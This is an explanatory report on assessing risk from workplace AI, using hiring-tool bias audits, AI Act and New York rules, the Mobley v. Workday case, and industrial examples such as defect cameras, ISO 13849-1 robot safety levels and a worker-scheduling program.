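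A ratio of 0.6 doesn't prove that the tool discriminates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US agency responsible for equal employment calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". When few people are shortlisted, chance alone can produce a ratio that low. If the tool had shortlisted 3 of 50 women and 5 of 50 men, the ratio would also be 0.6, but two more women would have closed the gap. The result on the big vacancy is much harder to attribute to chance, because a gap that large would appear less than once in 1,000 tries if the tool treated the sexes alike.

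The men may also have had more of the required experience, in which case the assessor has to ask whether the job really requires it. If the tool gives higher scores for unbroken employment, it will mark down people who stopped work to raise children, and a trainee manager probably doesn't need an unbroken record.

A good ratio proves even less, because a lottery would score close to 1 in a large enough pool while ignoring everyone's qualifications. Gerchick and colleagues found a published audit that used a random-number function to generate its applicants' scores. The ratio also doesn't show whether the 50 people the tool wrongly rejected were mostly women or mostly men.

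The result also depends on the cut-off the auditor uses. Under New York City's rules, described below, auditors of scoring tools count the people who score above the median. If 2,400 of the 5,000 women and 2,600 of the 5,000 men do so, the rates are 48 and 52 per cent, and the ratio of 0.92 suggests little disparity. But the supermarket rejects 4,800 of those 5,000 high scorers, and the ratio among the 200 it keeps is still 0.6. An assessor should calculate the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses.

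Missing data can turn a pass into a failure. Suppose the tool had shortlisted 45 of the 500 women in the trial, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 100 applicants had not stated their sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how low a group's selection rate could be if everyone in the gap belonged to that group and the tool had rejected them all:

Lowest rate = selected ÷ (applied + missing) = 45 ÷ (500 + 100) = 7.5%

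Dividing by the men's 10 per cent gives 0.75, which is below the guideline. Under this assumption, which they acknowledge is deliberately extreme, 70 per cent of the ratios they examined could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

### Which versions the AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Commission's draft guidelines treat a tool that ranks applicants as high-risk even if recruiters can override it. Their example is very close to the supermarket's tool, since it compares CVs with job descriptions and produces scores or labels such as "high fit". The Commission considers it high-risk because these outputs are a primary input to the decision. A tool only has to appreciably influence the hiring process, for instance by putting some applications ahead of others, even if it doesn't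 determine who gets the job.

| Version | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| As bought | High-risk | It scores and filters applicants |
| With sampling | High-risk | Its purpose is the same |
| With the score hidden at first | High-risk | It still chooses the 200 files |
| Structuring files only | Exempt | It organises information without judging anyone |
| Add-on that writes job descriptions from the recruiter's requirements | Exempt | The recruiter has already set the requirements |
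| Add-on that chooses the requirements | High-risk | It influences who can succeed |

Sampling and hidden scores may make the process fairer, but neither changes the system's risk class, for the reasons given in the section on the AI Act. The add-ons matter because a vendor may sell them in the same package. The Commission warns that a job description based on past recruitment can carry discrimination into the new requirements. It would not exempt a tool that wrote its own job description and then judged CVs against it.

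The structuring version resembles the exempt format converter described earlier. The Commission also exempts a tool that organises CVs in a database that recruiters can search. But the exemption could easily be lost, because a recruiter could use a searchable database to do nearly the same job as a sourcing tool that finds people who match set criteria and generates a shortlist, which is high-risk. The vendor has a reasonable case for the exemption if the database merely returns everyone with a forklift licence, but a database that puts the "best matches" at the top is evaluating people. The same goes for a summary of an applicant's competences that affects who makes the shortlist.

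Checking a fact is different from judging its value. The Commission exempts a tool that looks up an applicant's professional accreditation in an official register, reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" and leaves any problem to staff. The supermarket could check licences this way, as long as a failed match prompted someone to look at the file. If the tool rejected those applicants automatically, it would be filtering applications.

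### What to ask the vendor

The supermarket's vendor built its tool on a language model from another company. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examine this kind of arrangement. Together with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, they developed a checklist that turns the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into questions for developers. They divide the work into five stages:

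1. **Parsing** extracts skills, education and previous jobs from the CV, and requirements from the job description.
2. **Representation** turns this information into lists of numbers, called vectors.
3. **Scoring** compares the vectors or asks a language model for a recommendation.
4. **Shortlisting** ranks the applicants.
5. **The final decision** stays with the personnel department.

The stages help an assessor locate an error. If a tool jumbles a two-column CV, the error occurs at parsing, and the later stages work correctly on the wrong information. The process also has the supermarket's weakness, because people get involved at the fifth stage, after software has removed most applicants at the fourth.

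A common way to compare a CV's vector *a* with the job description's vector *b* is cosine similarity:

Similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) have a similarity of 0.6. Real vectors contain far more numbers. The formula measures how closely a CV resembles the advertisement, which is only a rough guide to whether someone can run a shop. An applicant who borrows the advertisement's phrases might outscore a better applicant who doesn't.

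Punzi and colleagues note that methods also differ in how easily someone can audit them. Older tools rely mainly on shared keywords, which an assessor can check, but they may miss a "shift supervisor" when the employer asks for a "team leader". Newer methods capture more of the meaning but are less transparent.

Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which organise their checklist, can also organise an assessor's questions. These are examples for the supermarket:

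| Article | Subject | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Did the vendor consider wrongful rejections, or only bad hires? |
| 10 | Data | Did its test CVs include career breaks and foreign qualifications? |
| 11 | Technical documents | Which language model does the tool use, and which version? |
| 12 | Records | Can the chain retrieve a rejected applicant's score and the cut-off? |
| 13 | Information for the deployer | Which CV layouts does the tool misread? |
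| 14 | Human oversight | Can a recruiter open and reinstate a rejected file? |
| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | Does the same CV get the same score twice? |

The vendor may not know all the answers, because the supplier of a closed model can keep its workings secret and even an open model can be too complex to explain. The vendor is still responsible for the finished tool's compliance. Punzi and colleagues describe how, without information about the model's workings, the employer struggles to oversee the tool and applicants may not get the meaningful explanation that Article 86 entitles them to.

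An assessor can fill some of the gaps by testing the tool from outside. She can submit the same CV with another name, layout or graduation year and compare the scores. A ten-point drop after changing only the name is good evidence that the chain should not use the tool, even though the test doesn't explain how the model works. If the vendor's contract forbids such tests, she should record that in the assessment too.

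### The rating

The assessor first rates the tool, as bought, as high risk because it could discriminate. The rating stays high after the assessor considers oversight, because the recruiter catches none of the wrongful rejections and nobody has explained the ratio of 0.6.

Sampling would reduce wrongful rejections by about a third. That is worthwhile, but too little to change the rating while the gap between men and women remains unexplained. The assessor would advise the chain not to send automatic rejections until it has investigated the gap, and to sample after that. She would also ask the chain to give rejected applicants a way to reach someone who can reopen their file.

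The structuring version could get a medium rating. A parsing error could still hide a qualification, and 20 strong applicants would still miss out, but a person would have looked at every application. The chain would also need to measure its own readers' impact ratio, since discrimination could occur even without the score.

### New York lets employers decide whether the law covers them

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under its Local Law 144, an employer must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex and race every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules limit this to three situations:

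- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

The supermarket's tool would meet the test, because the score is the only factor in 9,800 rejections. The chain could argue that a recruiter chooses among 200 people after reading their files and meeting them, and that the score counts for little by then. That is accurate for the shortlist, but it omits the applicants already rejected on their scores alone.

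*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that two employers can use identical models and have different duties because they describe their procedures differently. In late 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

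Those figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have sent notices only to applicants. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether the absence is lawful. Colorado's presumption, described earlier, would avoid part of the problem by making the employer show that a score it looked at did not matter.

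The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8, and several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so the supermarket could publish 0.6 and keep using the tool, but publishing that ratio would give rejected women evidence for a lawsuit under other laws.

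Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, which covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 companies, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. The earlier result counts ratios and this one counts audits, each of which can contain a dozen or more ratios, so the two conflict less than they appear to. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a supermarket could publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants.

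The city did little to test employers' claims in the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The city department in charge had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones in the same set. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, which include interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools. At the supermarket, a demonstration would let an inspector watch what happens to application number 201.

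### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit concerns the responsibility of a vendor, Workday, which sells recruitment software to thousands of organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used its AI tools and was rejected every time. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays Reuters, reports that some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs argue that this raises doubts about whether a person had looked at the applications. A fast rejection is a useful warning sign, but an employer can also reject people quickly with a simple rule, such as requiring a licence.

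Workday denies discriminating. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep "full control and human oversight". The court found this insufficient to end the case. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, the judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be its customers' *agent*, because they had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. Whether they did is one of the facts the parties still have to establish, and the law firm Seyfarth doubts that most employers would describe their use of AI that way.

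The judge also rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The case continues on *disparate impact*, the theory that a neutral-looking practice can unlawfully disadvantage a protected group. In May 2025, she let people aged 40 or over join a collective age claim. The legal standard for this step is low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability.

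Workday opposed that request on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. It says there is no evidence that the tools scored or screened most of the 15,000. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

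The comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applications end in rejection or silence, with or without AI. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's software in 2024 and that employers made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. Testing whether a feature made a difference would require comparing different groups' selection rates at employers that used it and at employers that didn't. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include applicants' ages.

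According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot obtain it. She has since refused to dismiss the claims under California law and denied Workday an early appeal on whether applicants can bring disparate-impact claims about age. She will hear both November disputes on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

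Unlike these plaintiffs, an employer can demand test results before it signs a contract. The supermarket should also record each applicant's score, the cut-off, the version of the tool and whether anyone opened the file. Without that record, a rejected applicant might never be able to show that the tool had scored her, and the supermarket could not show that a person had read her application.

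## A worked assessment in industrial production

A hypothetical plant presses steel covers for coffee machines and uses AI for three jobs. A camera rejects scratched covers, a vision system stops a robot arm when a person comes near, and a scheduling program assigns workers to machines. The three systems need different risk ratings, even though they are all in the same sector and two use the same kind of image recognition. Their mistakes hurt different people in different ways, and people can correct only some of those mistakes in time.

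### The scratch camera

The camera inspects 10,000 covers a day, of which 200 have scratches. It misses 10 of those and rejects 98 covers that are fine. Each cover costs €4 to make, so the plant loses €392 a day by scrapping good ones. Ten customers a day may find a scratch on their new coffee machine, which they can send back.

An inspector needs 96 minutes to look at all 288 rejected covers for 20 seconds each. At €30 an hour, this costs €48 and saves up to €392, so the check is worth paying for. But the plant would wrong nobody by skipping the check, because it would lose only its own money. The assessor therefore rates the camera as low risk with or without the inspector.

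### The same camera on brake parts

The plant then wins an order for brake calipers, the clamps that press a car's brake pads against the disc, and retrains the camera to look for cracks. Suppose its error rates stay the same, so it misses 5 per cent of bad parts and rejects 1 per cent of good ones. Of the 10,000 calipers made each day, 10 have cracks. The camera misses a cracked one every two days, or 125 in a year of 250 working days.

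The inspection system used to miss 2,500 scratched covers a year. It now checks brake calipers for cracks and misses 95 per cent fewer defects, but the risk is much higher because a cracked caliper can fail when a driver brakes. The driver can't see the crack, and a pedestrian she hits never chose to rely on the plant's inspection. The assessor now grades the possible harm as very high.

The inspector's check no longer protects anyone, because she looks only at rejected calipers and the dangerous ones are among those the camera accepted. It can even add to the danger, since if she wrongly passes 1 per cent of the 2,375 cracked calipers the camera rejects each year, she sends about 24 more to the car maker. Moving her to the accepted parts would achieve little. If she re-examined a random 200 a day, she would see about 2 per cent of them and find two or three of the 125 cracked calipers the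 camera misses each year.

Testing every caliper again by another method, such as ultrasound, would do far more. If that test also misses 5 per cent of cracks, and its misses are independent of the camera's, about six cracked calipers a year get past both. The real number would probably be higher, because very fine cracks are hard to find by any method.

An engineer can still check the system each morning by running 20 calipers with known cracks past the camera. The camera should miss about one. If it misses four or more, which would happen by chance only about one morning in sixty, the engineer has good reason to stop the line. If the plant also stores every image with the caliper's serial number, it can recall the doubtful parts before they fail.

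### How ISO 13849-1 grades the robot

The robot arm lifts stacks of steel sheet and could crush a worker. Engineers grade this kind of hazard with ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. They make three judgements about the hazard and follow them through a *risk graph* to a *required performance level*, which runs from a, the least demanding, to e. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains the choices:

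- **Severity** is either a slight injury that normally heals (S1) or a serious one, meaning death or an injury that normally doesn't heal (S2).
- **Exposure** is either rare and brief (F1) or frequent or long (F2). Entering the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes is frequent, and spending more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there is long.
- **Avoidance** is either possible under specific conditions (P1) or scarcely possible (P2).

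| Injury and exposure | Worker can avoid the harm (P1) | Worker can scarcely avoid it (P2) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight, rare (S1, F1) | a | b |
| Slight, frequent (S1, F2) | b | c |
| Serious, rare (S2, F1) | c | d |
| Serious, frequent (S2, F2) | d | e |

The performance level limits how often the *safety function* may fail dangerously. Here the safety function is the whole chain that detects a person and stops the arm, from the camera to the brakes. A chart in Venus Automation's *Safety Guidelines* (2024) gives the boundaries:

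| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | In other words, fewer than one in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 333,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

A dangerous failure causes an accident only if someone is in the arm's way before anybody notices the fault.

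Engineers choose the level as if the safety function did not exist, much as an assessor first grades harm without considering oversight. The engineers may still consider protection that works independently of the controls, such as a fence.

### Two robot cells that differ by a storage rack

The plant has two robot cells with identical arms. The gearing prevents either arm from moving faster than 0.25 metres a second, so an arm needs at least four seconds to cover a metre. A worker enters each cell every ten minutes to deliver steel. She can step back onto open floor in one cell, but a storage rack blocks her way out of the other.

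| | Open floor | Storage rack |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious (S2) | Serious (S2) |
| Exposure | Frequent (F2) | Frequent (F2) |
| Avoidance | Possible (P1) | Scarcely possible (P2) |
| Required level | d | e |
| Permitted dangerous failures | Fewer than 1 in 1 million hours | Fewer than 1 in 10 million hours |
| At 6,000 hours a year | Fewer than 1 in 167 years | Fewer than 1 in 1,667 years |

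A manufacturer may sell a hundred cells, which makes these limits more reasonable than they look for a single cell. At level d, a hundred cells could together have up to 0.6 dangerous failures a year, or roughly one every 20 months, compared with about one every 17 years at level e.

The rack alone makes the requirement ten times stricter, so the plant could lower the requirement by moving the rack. A person's ability to avert harm therefore directly affects the risk estimate, as it does in the German criticality schemes. In the risk graph, that person is the worker in danger, which is safer than relying on a manager who could press a button somewhere else.

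Engineers can give this credit only for an escape that would still be possible if the controls failed. IFA gives the example of rollers that turn away from an operator's hand, which can't trap the hand in normal operation but could if a control fault reversed them. If software rather than gearing limited the arm's speed, a fault could remove the worker's four seconds, and the engineers would have to treat the harm as scarcely avoidable.

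Training the worker would not make up for the rack either. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview of the standard's latest version by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), lists three conditions, any one of which rules out avoidance: the danger arises too fast, there is no room to escape, or the worker can't perceive the danger. A lack of skill and a complicated machine count against avoidance only in combination with other problems.

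The graph's steps are set by convention rather than measured. When a worker is often exposed to a risk of serious injury, the plant may use controls that fail ten times as often if she can step aside than if she can't. When she is rarely exposed to the same risk, the controls may fail only three times as often, although stepping aside protects her equally well in both cases.

Engineers may also lower the required level by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely, for example because similar machines have had few accidents. The latest edition requires them to justify and document this. IFA adds that the result must not be lower than the level of the machines used for comparison. Those machines may have had few accidents because their safeguards were good, so their record doesn't justify weaker ones. An organisation that drops a human reviewer because reviewed decisions rarely go wrong makes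 the same mistake.

### Half a second is too short for a supervisor

The plant's managers now want to replace both arms with ones that move at 2 metres a second. At that speed a worker could barely get out of the way even on open floor, so both cells need level e. To save money, the managers suggest a simpler vision system and a supervisor who watches both cells from a desk with a stop button.

DGUV explains that designers have to specify a *permitted response time*, which runs from the event that should trigger the safety function until the machine is in a safe state. Suppose the arm must be still within half a second of a worker's stepping into its area. These times are also invented:

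| | Time to react | Time to brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| Supervisor | 1 second | 0.3 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

A one-second reaction time is a generous assumption for a supervisor who watches two cells and may go for months without seeing anything wrong. Even if she reacts that quickly, the arm travels 2 metres before she presses the button. She cannot act before the harm occurs, so her catch rate for this hazard is zero, however conscientious she is. She lacks what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

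The engineering rules also lead to this result. Designing out the hazard comes first, followed by technical safeguards such as guards and sensors. Information and organisational measures, which include a supervisor at a desk, come last. IFA considers these acceptable only in exceptional cases, when technical protection isn't economically reasonable.

The stop button is still worth having. IFA classes emergency stops as complementary protection, for cases where the main safeguards have failed or someone has defeated them. A colleague could use the button to stop an arm that has pinned someone, or one that is moving strangely while the cell is empty. But the plant can't use it to justify a worse vision system.

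### Oversight before and after the stop

People can oversee a robot this fast by deciding in advance how it must behave, checking that it does, and reviewing its behaviour afterwards. They remain in command of the robot, and some decisions about it still need a human in the loop.

**Validation** comes before the robot starts work. Designers write down what triggers the stop, how quickly the arm must halt and what must happen before it moves again. Someone reviews that specification before the detailed design begins, and engineers validate the finished system by analysis and at least a functional test. For the vision system, the test should include people who are crouching, carrying boxes or using a wheelchair, since a model may recognise an upright adult and miss the others.

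The performance level does not measure how well the model recognises people. Its failure rates cover random component failures, such as a sticking relay. IFA distinguishes these from systematic faults, such as software errors, which are present in the design from the start. A vision system with reliable hardware could still miss every worker in a dark jacket. The standard includes measures against software faults, but its software section has no specific requirements for AI, according to DGUV.

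Testing alone can't close this gap. Workers enter a cell six times an hour. If every missed person counted as a dangerous failure, level e would allow fewer than one miss in 60 million entries. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the plant would need about 180 million staged entries with no misses. Staging one every ten seconds, day and night, would take 57 years.

The plant therefore shouldn't make the vision model its only protection. It could put a light curtain at the entrance to the cell. This is a row of beams that cuts the power when someone breaks it, even if the model has missed them. The vision system could then slow the arm as a person approaches, making abrupt stops rarer.

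**Limits** restrict what the arm can do when the AI is wrong. Engineers can cap its speed, force and range of movement with safety functions that don't depend on the vision model. A lower speed also gives the other safeguards more time to work.

The arm stops automatically because a person would react too slowly, but it shouldn't restart just because the camera no longer sees anyone. A worker first checks that the cell is empty and then presses a reset button. This human-in-the-loop oversight works because a restart can wait. The button should be where the worker can see the whole cell. The latest edition of the standard also restricts remote access, because someone at a distance may not notice a person near the machine.

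Stopping too often is also dangerous. If the vision system halts the arm 40 times in an eight-hour shift for no reason, and each restart takes two minutes, the workers lose 80 minutes of production, and sooner or later somebody will tape over the camera. DGUV reports that the standard now requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat safety functions, so an assessor should ask how often the system stops unnecessarily as well as how often it fails to detect a person.

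**Logs** let engineers find problems that nobody could have corrected at the time. A record of each stop, with the distance between the arm and the person, might show that the arm stops closer to people in the late afternoon, when low sun shines into the lens. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes an imaginary near miss that shows the need for such records. An AI emergency brake on a forklift fails to recognise a worker, and the driver stops just in time. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

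### What EU law counts as a safety component

The AI Act classifies the plant's two cameras differently. Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a *safety component* of a regulated product. A system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Commission's examples of the first kind include a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a stop.

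The second kind matters because a provider controls how it describes a system's purpose but not what happens when the system fails. The Commission compares two programs for home heating. One makes a gas burner more efficient, but a fault in it could cause the burner to produce carbon monoxide, so the program is a safety component. The other adjusts the heating to a family's habits, and a fault would only leave them cold or with a higher bill, so it is not a safety component. The danger must be realistic in the product concerned, not just theoretically possible.

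In July 2026, the European Union used the Digital Omnibus to add an explicit exclusion to its definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes AI that people use solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Legislators thought the old definition was unclear and could classify too many systems as high-risk. A system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

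The exclusion covers the scratch camera, because the camera controls quality and a missed scratch injures nobody. It might not cover a program that shortens the robot arm's route to save time. Although that program optimises performance, the exception applies if a fault could swing the arm into a worker's path. The exclusion probably removes few systems that the old definition clearly covered, because it applies only where safety isn't involved. It mainly makes it easier for makers of harmless software to argue that their systems fall outside the definition.

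The brake camera is harder to classify. The Commission's draft treats detecting worn safety-related parts as a safety function, and finding cracks in new ones seems very similar. But a safety component must be part of a regulated product, and this camera stays in the plant when the caliper goes into a car. A lawyer could argue that the camera is a component of the inspection machine and that its failure endangers drivers. However, the regulated product must also require an outside safety check, and the inspection machine may not. The camera could therefore fall outside the high-risk class even though it misses 125 cracked calipers each year, but that would not justify a lower rating in an ethical assessment.

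It is also unclear whether the robot needs an outside check. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the EU's Machinery Regulation, lists six categories of machinery that must have one. Two concern safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Like the great majority of AI systems in use, the plant's vision model learned before installation and has not changed since. If "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep learning after installation, the model is outside both categories. Cristal Standards (2025) favours a reading based on a system's capabilities, not only on when it learns. Manufacturers need to know which reading applies because it affects whether an outside body has to examine the system that keeps workers away from the arm.

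### Why machinery now has its own AI rules

Until July 2026, high-risk AI in machinery was due to come under the AI Act's full requirements. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in Section B, and the human oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 are not among them.

The Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, will contain the AI requirements instead. The European Commission has to add them through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. The Commission does not have to reflect the deployer's oversight duties in Article 26. The plant would still have duties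 under workplace safety law, but they are not written for AI.

The legislators' stated reason is that the two laws might overlap. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says a manufacturer shouldn't have to assess a safety component under the AI Act and then again as part of the complete machine under the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

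European trade unions object to the change. industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, called it "a major regulatory gap for industrial AI systems". It sees the move as part of a longer retreat, in which negotiators had already cut from 25 to six the categories of machinery that need an outside check. Ståhl and Romani, who write for the European Trade Union Confederation, complain that safeguards for machinery are unsettled until August 2028 and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer them.

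Their point about timing is weaker than it looks. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk products had not started to apply, and the same amendment postponed them to 2 August 2028 for products that stayed in Section A, such as lifts. Protection for machinery workers would therefore have been delayed by a year even if machinery had stayed in that section. If the delegated acts arrive on time, these workers will wait no longer than anyone else.

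The unions have a stronger argument about content. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until there are AI standards for machinery, but Ståhl and Romani point out that a standard can't create a protection the law doesn't guarantee. Only one of those standards existed by October 2026. The machinery rules do already contain some relevant requirements, though. Cristal Standards' *Understand the new Essential Health and Safety Requirements under the Machinery Regulation* mentions requirements on keeping logs and limiting how machine-learning systems behave.

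The unions also dispute that overlap made the move necessary. In a letter during the negotiations, industriAll Europe argued that the AI Act already had mechanisms to prevent duplication. The European Union acknowledges these mechanisms in the amendment, noting that manufacturers can include AI checks in their existing risk and quality management. The legislators evidently thought this was not simple enough, but a less drastic remedy was available.

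Until the delegated acts apply, the plant can use its purchase contract to ask the robot's supplier for the detection test results, the permitted response time, the known situations in which the model misses people, and access to the logs.

### Software that allocates work by past behaviour

Each evening, the scheduling program scores the 40 people on the next morning's shift by their past output, their errors and how often they have turned down overtime, then assigns them to machines. The highest scorers get skilled jobs that pay an extra €2 an hour, or €3,220 a year for 46 weeks of 35 hours.

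One machine, press 4, jams often and turns out 15 per cent fewer parts than the others. A worker who spends a week there drops to the bottom of the ranking. The program gives the worst machine to the lowest scorer, so it sends her back to press 4, where her output stays low. She may lose the bonus for months because of a fault in the press.

The scores can also discriminate against workers with a damaged shoulder, who may be slower at some jobs, and parents of small children, who may turn down more overtime. If low scorers get the heaviest lifting, the program could make a damaged shoulder worse. The assessor grades the loss of income as medium and the possible discrimination as high.

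A supervisor approves the schedule each evening, so the system formally has a human in the loop. He spends five minutes on it, or 7.5 seconds per worker. He sees names and machines but no scores, and usually makes one or two changes to separate people who quarrel. He catches none of the errors caused by press 4, because nothing on his screen would reveal them.

Unlike the supervisor at the robot desk, he has time to prevent the harm, because the program finishes the schedule at eight in the evening and the shift starts at six. The plant could make his review useful by giving him an extra half-hour and showing him the reasons for each score and how a worker's output compares with that of others on the same machine. Workers should be able to see their scores too, since the woman on press 4 knows about the jams and he may not.

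The plant can test the scores by assigning workers to machines at random for a few weeks. If output at press 4 stays 15 per cent lower whoever runs it, the program has been wrongly attributing the effect of the press to the workers. A similar test of the robot would be unacceptable because it would mean exposing people to it at random. Assigning workers to a slower press for a few weeks is reasonable, provided the plant pays everyone the bonus during the test.

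The program is high-risk under the AI Act because the employment entry in Annex III covers AI intended to allocate tasks based on people's individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance. The supervisor's approval doesn't change this classification, and because the program profiles workers, no exemption is available. A program that simply rotated everyone through the machines, or that considered only which machines were free and who held a crane licence, would probably be outside the entry.

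Moving machinery out of the Act's main rules should not affect this program, because the change covers systems that are high-risk as products or safety components. But the two kinds of system can be hard to separate in practice. *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch's critique of the amendment, points out that AI embedded in machinery can affect how fast people work and how tasks are allocated, as well as safety, while machinery law was not designed to cover the full range of risks to fundamental rights. If the robot's maker added a feature that sped up the arm for "efficient" workers, an assessor would have to examine it both as a physical hazard and as a decision about people.

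### Rating the three systems

The assessor records each rating twice, first without counting any safeguards and then counting only those the plant has tested. The brake camera has its own row because it amounts to a new application.

| System | No credit for safeguards | With tested safeguards | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch camera | Low | Low | Not high-risk |
| Brake camera | Very high | High, once every caliper has a second test | Unclear, possibly not high-risk |
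| Robot vision system | Very high | Medium, with a light curtain and independent limits | Safety component; high-risk if an outside check is required |
| Scheduling program | High | High, until the plant corrects the scores | High-risk |

The robot could kill someone, but it is rated lower than the scheduling program, which costs workers a bonus. This is because the robot has a light curtain that works even when the AI fails, and engineers can test how fast the arm stops. The scheduling program's only safeguard is a supervisor who cannot see its mistakes. Without the light curtain, the robot's rating would return to very high. The brake camera is still rated higher than the robot because a few cracked calipers a year would reach the road even with the second test.

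All these ratings assume that the plant keeps each system's data separate. Suppose a manager improves the scheduling program by adding the number of rejected covers from each worker's machine and the number of times each worker made the robot stop. Data from the previously harmless scratch camera now affects people's pay. Workers also have a reason to avoid triggering the safety system, perhaps by reaching around the light curtain to pick up a dropped sheet. The plant can prevent this by recording robot stops without names, since engineers need to know how close the arm came to a person but seldom who that person was.
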